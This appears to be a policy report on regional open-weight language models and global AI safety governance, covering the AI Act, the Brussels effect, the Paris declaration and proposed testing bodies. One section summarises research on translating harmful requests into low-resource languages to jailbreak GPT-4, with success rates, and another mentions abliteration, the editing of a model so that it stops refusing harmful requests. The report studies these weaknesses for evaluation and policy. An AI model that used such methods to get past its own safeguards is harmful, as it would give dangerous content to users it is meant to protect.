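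The experiment used a small American model from 2023, and later models may retain their safety behaviour better. It also tested the case where a developer does nothing to preserve safety. A developer that includes safety examples in the further training can keep much of the model's original safety behaviour, or improve on it.

Choi and colleagues, for example, made safety in Korean contexts one of the goals of K-EXAONE 2.0's further training. LG reports in the model card that the score rose from 96.1 to 99.8 on LG's own KGC-Safety test and from 60.9 to 89.5 on ROK-Fortress, a geopolitical test. The near-perfect score on LG's own test means little, but the large gain on ROK-Fortress is some evidence that further training doesn't have to weaken a model.

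The risk AI Singapore warns about therefore comes less from adding Khmer or Tamil to a model than from leaving the safety work to whoever downloads it.

### How well safeguards work in other languages

Most developers do the bulk of their safety training in English. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used ordinary translation software to translate 520 harmful requests into 12 languages and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4. They counted an attack as successful if the request got a harmful answer in any language in a group.

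| Languages | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| English only | About 1% |
| Widely used online, such as Italian and Mandarin | 11% |
| Less widely used online, such as Thai and Bengali | 22% |
| Rare online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic | 79% |

Grouping languages exaggerates the gap with English, because an attacker who tries several languages has several chances. But attacks in Zulu alone succeeded about 53 percent of the time, so the weakness was real. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times since, so the exact figures are weak evidence about its current models.

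*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern among people who meant no harm. It estimates that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were about three times as likely to give harmful content in languages with little online text as in those with a lot. A Javanese speaker could therefore get a worse answer about self-harm than an English speaker who asked the same question.

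A later test by governments found a much smaller gap. In 2025 public AI safety bodies led by Singapore, including those of Japan, South Korea and Canada, tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, among them Malay, Korean, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as crime, privacy and attempts to bypass safeguards. Safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though this varied with the language and the type of harm. The testers also found that humans needed to check the grades an AI model gave the answers, so studies that rely on automatic grading, including the one on fine-tuning, may contain unnoticed errors.

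SEA-LION was one of four models in a red-teaming challenge that Singapore organised in late 2024, along with Cohere's Aya and models from Anthropic and Meta. More than 300 people from nine Asian countries tried to draw out biased answers about their own cultures. About 69 percent of the successful attempts were in regional languages and the rest in English, so a test only in English would have missed most of what they found. This doesn't show that regional languages are twice as risky, because the result depends on how many attempts people made in each.

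Continued pre-training could make this better as well as worse. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that safety training helped in languages with a lot of text but barely helped in those with little. They attribute this to pre-training, because a model that hardly understands a language can't learn much from safety examples in it. If they are right, a project such as SEA-LION provides the pre-training that was missing, and safety training in Khmer should work better on its model than on the original Llama. The regional project would then be best placed to do that safety training.

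### Whether anyone can recall a model

If the Commission orders a recall, a developer can easily withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers. With open weights, LG could delete its Hugging Face page and ask other sites to remove their copies, but it could not delete the files on private machines. If LG found a dangerous fault in K-EXAONE 2.0, it could publish a corrected version but could not make people switch to it.

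LG also gave up a legal power when it moved EXAONE to Apache 2.0. Under the old licence it could require users to destroy their copies, but Apache 2.0 grants permanent rights to anyone who keeps to its terms. The loss is probably modest, because a hospital in Milan that would have obeyed an order to delete EXAONE would probably also respond to a public safety warning, and a fraud gang would ignore both.

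People who favour open release reply that somebody could abuse the power to recall a model. The US order cut off Anthropic's customers in June 2026, but nobody could do the same to a ministry running Falcon or SEA-LION in its own data centre. The ministry can also keep citizens' records on its own machines and adapt the model to a language that a large company has ignored. This argument is strongest for countries with no developer of their own.

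Open weights give users less independence when the model is too large for them to run themselves. LG's instructions for running K-EXAONE 2.0 use two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each. Most schools and small firms can't come close to affording sixteen such chips, so they would have to rent access from a company that can cut them off. An 8-billion-parameter SEA-LION model gives its users much more freedom because it runs on a good desktop computer.

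Open release also makes scrutiny easier. Qi and colleagues could test Llama 2 as they did because they had the weights, and anyone can repeat LG's safety tests with new questions without LG's permission. A developer that offers only an API can change the model after a critical study appears, or close the researcher's account. But scrutiny finds faults after release, when it is too late to withdraw the copies, so it helps the next version most.

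The harm a release can do depends on what people could already download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) use "marginal risk" to mean the extra danger a release adds compared with existing models and ordinary tools such as web search. K-EXAONE 2.0 adds little marginal risk. In LG's own results, it scores below the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nearly every test of knowledge, mathematics and coding, so a criminal who wanted a capable model without supervision would choose the Chinese one.

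The marginal risk argument is weaker for regional models than it first appears. A model that writes fluent Hausa or Khmer may be no better at chemistry than its base model, but much better at fraud in a language where clumsy text used to give fraudsters away. It may be the first good tool for fraud in that language, and comparing it with a stronger English model would miss this danger. Judging releases by marginal risk can also mislead over time, because each developer can cite the previous release to justify adding a little more risk.

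For the models these developers have published so far, the case for openness is stronger. The harms that regional models make easier are mostly ones that banks and police already deal with, and the benefits go to people whom the leading companies serve badly. The balance would change if LG or another developer reached the frontier and published a model that could substantially help someone build a weapon or break into critical systems. In either case, the developer has one chance to test the model before copies spread, and of the five regional projects, only Fanar has shown much evidence of such testing.

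## The effect on safety norms worldwide

A safety norm exists when developers in many countries follow a practice because they expect their peers to follow it too, even where no law requires it. Apertus, Cohere and LG are too few examples to show that such a norm exists. People who argue that the EU is setting the world's AI norms usually rely on one of four measures, and each can rise without the next one rising.

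| Measure | Example of an increase | Why the next measure may not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Laws copied | A parliament adopts the AI Act's risk categories | Nobody enforces the law, so companies publish nothing |
| Documents published | A developer posts a training-content summary | It describes data the developer would have used anyway |
| Practices changed | A developer deletes web pages whose owners opted out | This protects publishers but makes the model no less dangerous |
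| Models made safer | Outside testers find that fewer attacks succeed | Not applicable, since this is the intended result |

Complying with the AI Act does especially little for safety when developers fall below its safety threshold. If all of these developers complied everywhere, publishers would be better protected and customers better informed, but K-EXAONE 2.0 would be no less useful to hackers.

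Even thorough safety work may not make a model safe. In late November 2026 the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute warned the prime minister that no existing method ensures that a model always behaves as its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques would keep more capable systems safe. Developers can also make models safer without any foreign rule. Qatar's Fanar team built an Arabic safety filter that the AI Act did not require.

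### How many countries have copied the AI Act

Far fewer legislatures have copied the AI Act than copied the GDPR. In an essay from about 2025 for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, Anda Bologa found only two countries, Canada and Brazil, drafting similar frameworks. Peru already had two AI laws that followed the European model and 17 more bills, but analysts doubted that it could enforce them. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, Australia and New Zealand had chosen lighter approaches.

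Norway was writing the EU's AI Act into its own law. This is weak evidence of the Act's appeal, because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area and has to adopt most of the EU's single-market rules.

Bologa offers several explanations for the low count. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo blames the Act's complexity, since it combines product-safety checks, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute. Marco Almada and Anca Radu attribute the low count to the EU acting before the G7 and other international bodies had finished their own work. Bologa adds that start-ups must pay auditors before they can launch a product. That overstates the burden because, as Crum notes, makers of high-risk systems can largely certify themselves.

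The count is now out of date. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and that June its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country would not pursue comprehensive AI regulation alone, according to *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025). Brazil's Senate approved a bill in late 2024 that divides AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk. Industry pressure had already weakened some of its provisions for high-risk systems, and the lower house had yet to consider the bill when Bologa wrote.

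Other countries have since legislated. Peru issued detailed rules under its main AI law in September 2025. Kazakhstan and Vietnam both passed laws late that year that sort AI systems by risk. Kazakhstan's law bans some of the same uses as the EU's AI Act, including social scoring, and Vietnam's requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems. Taiwan's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2025, mostly sets out principles for ministries to develop. Greenleaf also names Chile among the countries whose legislators have emulated the EU's Act, but Bologa doesn't mention it.

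Nearly every AI law now refers to risk and transparency, so shared vocabulary is poor evidence of copying. A better test is whether a company that complied with the local law would already have done much of the work the EU requires. Vietnam's assessments might pass that test, but South Korea's law mostly would not. Bologa explains that the developer of a sensitive application there files a risk review with the science ministry and can decide for itself whether to seek outside certification, and officials do most of their checking after launch.

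Peru, Kazakhstan and Vietnam have laws that at least loosely resemble the EU's AI Act, and Brazil may join them. It is hard to name a country that clearly combines such a law with effective enforcement and fines that would worry a large company. These laws deal mainly with finished applications, so they matter more to a Korean company selling recruitment software in Hanoi than to one that publishes a language model online.

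### What a citation in a company report shows

The most widely quoted figures on company documents come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity whose AI Company Data Initiative gathered more than 100,000 data points on almost 3,000 companies. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 47 percent of the companies that cited the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU. The foundation considers this evidence of a Brussels effect, though not yet a broad one.

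The 47 percent is a share of a small group, as the approximate numbers show.

| Group | Share of the group above | Number of companies |
|---|---|---|
| All companies studied | | 2,973 |
| Have a formal framework for governing AI | 13% | 386 |
| Cite the AI Act | 53% | 205 |
| Have headquarters outside the EU | 47% | 96 |

Ninety-six companies, about 3 percent of those in the study, were based outside the EU and cited the Act. About 34 of them were American. Probably about 27 were Asian, mostly technology companies in global supply chains.

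Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* says the data come from companies' public disclosures and survey answers. Each investor supporting the project can nominate up to 100 companies from its portfolio, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), so the companies are not a random sample of the world's businesses. The report's case studies include telecoms companies, a bank and the chemicals maker BASF, which mostly use AI rather than train large models. The findings are therefore weak evidence about Upstage or TII.

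A citation means that the company named the Act as a framework its AI strategy follows, which is stronger than a passing mention but is still the company's own description. It also doesn't show that the company followed the Act voluntarily, because the Act can bind companies based outside the EU. A British bank, for example, may have duties under it because it assesses borrowers in Milan. Euronews introduced the findings by saying that the citing companies outside the EU had no legal obligation to follow the Act, but their location alone doesn't establish that. Only the companies that apply the Act where it doesn't bind them are evidence for Bradford's theory, and the figures don't separate them from the rest.

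The 47 percent would also be easier to interpret alongside the share of all companies in the study that were based outside the EU. If that share was 80 percent, or about 2,378 companies, then only 4 percent of non-EU companies would have cited the Act, compared with 18 percent of EU companies, and the Act would look much less like a worldwide standard.

Company practice lagged behind the documents. In the whole sample, 43.7 percent of companies publicly reported having an AI strategy, and 40 percent reported board or committee oversight. Only 12.4 percent reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, and Hajdari adds that nearly half of those had not worked out how this would operate. Of all the companies, 72 percent reported no assessment of their AI's impact. Some companies may do more than they publish, so the true figures could be better.

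Non-EU companies that cited the Act did better than EU companies on strategy, board oversight and openness about data. The Act may have improved their governance, but large companies with compliance departments are also more likely both to cite the Act and to describe their boards' work in detail. The foundation calls this its pilot year, and one year of data is not enough to establish whether the citation or the better governance came first.

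### Market power or mutual adjustment

Some still defend the market-power explanation. The opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, in The Brussels Times, applies Bradford's argument to the AI Act and suggests that global companies may follow the Act everywhere to avoid managing several sets of rules. It cites the Thomson Reuters Foundation's figures as early support, but concedes that a law can have influence without protecting anyone.

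Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* accepts that the Act will affect AI systems abroad and inspire similar laws. But it reserves the term "Brussels effect" for EU rules that become worldwide standards, which the Act has not achieved. Crum objects that companies can easily vary AI products by country and business customers can replace one model with another. This argument is convincing for applications but less so for training data, as the case of Apertus shows.

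Crum expects regulators to borrow selectively from one another, drawing on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of "experimentalist governance". On this view, the AI Act is one experiment among many, and the EU should expect to learn from other countries as well as teach them.

Much of Crum's argument concerns the Act itself, which contains few concrete requirements apart from its bans and a few disclosure rules. Standards bodies and codes supply the details, which companies and experts help to write, often drawing on experience outside Europe. The Act also follows two strategies at once, with national authorities supervising most high-risk applications and the AI Office supervising general-purpose models. The EU is still working out which approach it prefers, so other countries can hardly adopt its solution as a finished standard.

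The history of safety frameworks supports Crum. Anthropic published one in 2023, companies from several countries promised at Seoul in 2024 to write their own, and the EU's Code of Practice included them in 2025, which made a voluntary American practice part of how the EU enforces its law. South Korea also borrowed from more than one place. Its law follows the EU's outline, but its compute threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked.

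A defender of the market-power view can reply that the AI Office can take a model off the European market, whereas Singapore's guidelines are voluntary. Mutual adjustment is also hard to disprove, because almost any mixture of copying and divergence fits it. Crum wrote in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could impose fines, and strict enforcement might make companies and governments follow the EU more closely. So far, market power better explains the paperwork, while mutual adjustment better explains the ideas about testing models for dangerous capabilities.

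### The cost to countries without a vote

Both views treat the spread of good rules as desirable. Some critics object to the way rules spread, and a few call it regulatory imperialism. For example, a start-up in Guatemala that wants European customers must meet standards written by officials whom Guatemalans did not elect, and it has fewer lawyers and engineers than its European competitors. Once it has paid to comply, it may urge Guatemala's government to impose the same rules on its local rivals. The country could end up with a law that was designed for much richer countries and that it lacks the staff to enforce.

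The EU's best answer is that every government sets conditions for products sold in its own territory, and a company can avoid them by not selling there. Other countries can still reject the law, and most have. American chip controls are harder to avoid than the EU's rules.

That answer is weaker for open-weight models, because a single upload can create duties before the developer has any European customers. The EU could reduce the problem by estimating a law's costs abroad before passing it, or by exempting very small foreign developers from appointing a representative. The exemption would reduce Europeans' safety only slightly, since it need not apply to models above the safety threshold.

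Crum also discusses Almada and Radu's objection that the EU built the Act on product-safety law, which is too narrow to protect fundamental rights properly. If other countries copied the Act, they could spread this weakness along with its protections.

### Testing by safety institutes

Governments can also influence developers by agreeing on how to test models. Their main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its founding members included Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, but not India, Israel, Switzerland or the UAE. Members ran the 2025 test of safeguards in ten languages.

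Shared tests would help small developers most. A company in Phnom Penh that builds on SEA-LION, for example, could check its own safety training if it had a good set of questions in Khmer. LG's score on its own test would also be more credible alongside a score from an outside institute. But the network cannot make a developer submit a model, and passing its tests would not satisfy the AI Act.

On 9 November 2026, several governments and companies promised to extend this kind of work. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold test methods and results. The declaration builds on the Seoul commitments and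 the G7's Hiroshima process but does not mention the AI Act, even though France hosted the meeting. This fits Crum's view better than Bradford's.

Cohere signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Sakana AI may have signed too, since it is listed in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada but not in the Dutch government's copy, which is dated a day later. The Dutch copy also adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone to the list of countries. Neither copy lists a Korean, Emirati or Indian developer.

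Frontier developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and have ways to shut down operations within their control. The last promise would not cover downloaded copies of Cohere's Command A+. The signatories also acknowledge the danger of abliteration (editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests) but don't agree on a remedy.

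*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration too weak. It sets no shared limit on acceptable risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Its main commitments apply to developers of frontier models, but it doesn't define that term, so Cohere could sign and reasonably say that the commitments do not yet apply to it.

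### What governments have only proposed

Three more ambitious plans were under discussion in early December 2026. The table includes the Paris declaration for comparison.

| Initiative | Status | What it could mean for a middle-power developer |
|---|---|---|
| Paris declaration | Signed, but not a binding law | Access to shared tests, if governments create the repository |
| Canada's Technology Stability Board | Proposed | International evaluation of a model before release |
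| Britain's Manchester Compact | Proposed | Independent checks and faster reporting of incidents |
| The EU's global pact | Sought by the EU | Unclear until governments discuss specific terms |

Canada's plan for a global tech stability board would change developers' work the most. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Solomon wants the board to evaluate models before their release. Evaluation before release matters most for open-weight models. Uuk reports that a group of campaigners and researchers asked EU leaders in November to support the idea. But on 3 December Solomon was still telling reporters that governments needed to set up a board quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

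Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney has compared the board to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate financial regulators. That body cannot fine banks and relies on its members to put its recommendations into their own rules. If the new board worked the same way, Upstage would have to follow its advice only if the Korean government made it a requirement.

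Britain wants the G20 to agree the Manchester Compact during Britain's 2027 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people stay in control of AI, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good. The main weakness of G42's and LG's safety work is that the companies largely assess themselves, which outside checks would address. But Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE are not members of the G20, so their developers might remain outside the agreement.

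The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments without their own testers even if the compact fails. The compact faces considerable obstacles. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable. Britain intends to seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so slow negotiations could delay rules in Britain too.

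The EU renewed its push for a global pact after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Uuk, summarising a *Financial Times* report, writes that the Commission is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen expects progress to take time. The United States has resisted such efforts. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that the United States rejected calls for AI regulation in September, while 20 countries, including Canada, issued a joint statement at the UN in favour of stronger oversight.

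How governments define a frontier model would largely determine whether any of these plans reach the developers in Seoul, Abu Dhabi or Toronto. A relative definition like the one in the Seoul commitments could keep exempting them, while a fixed threshold for dangerous capabilities would eventually cover them. South Korea could adopt a fixed threshold without a treaty. Its science ministry could require the remaining contest teams to pass the same safety test before they receive their next allocation of chips.
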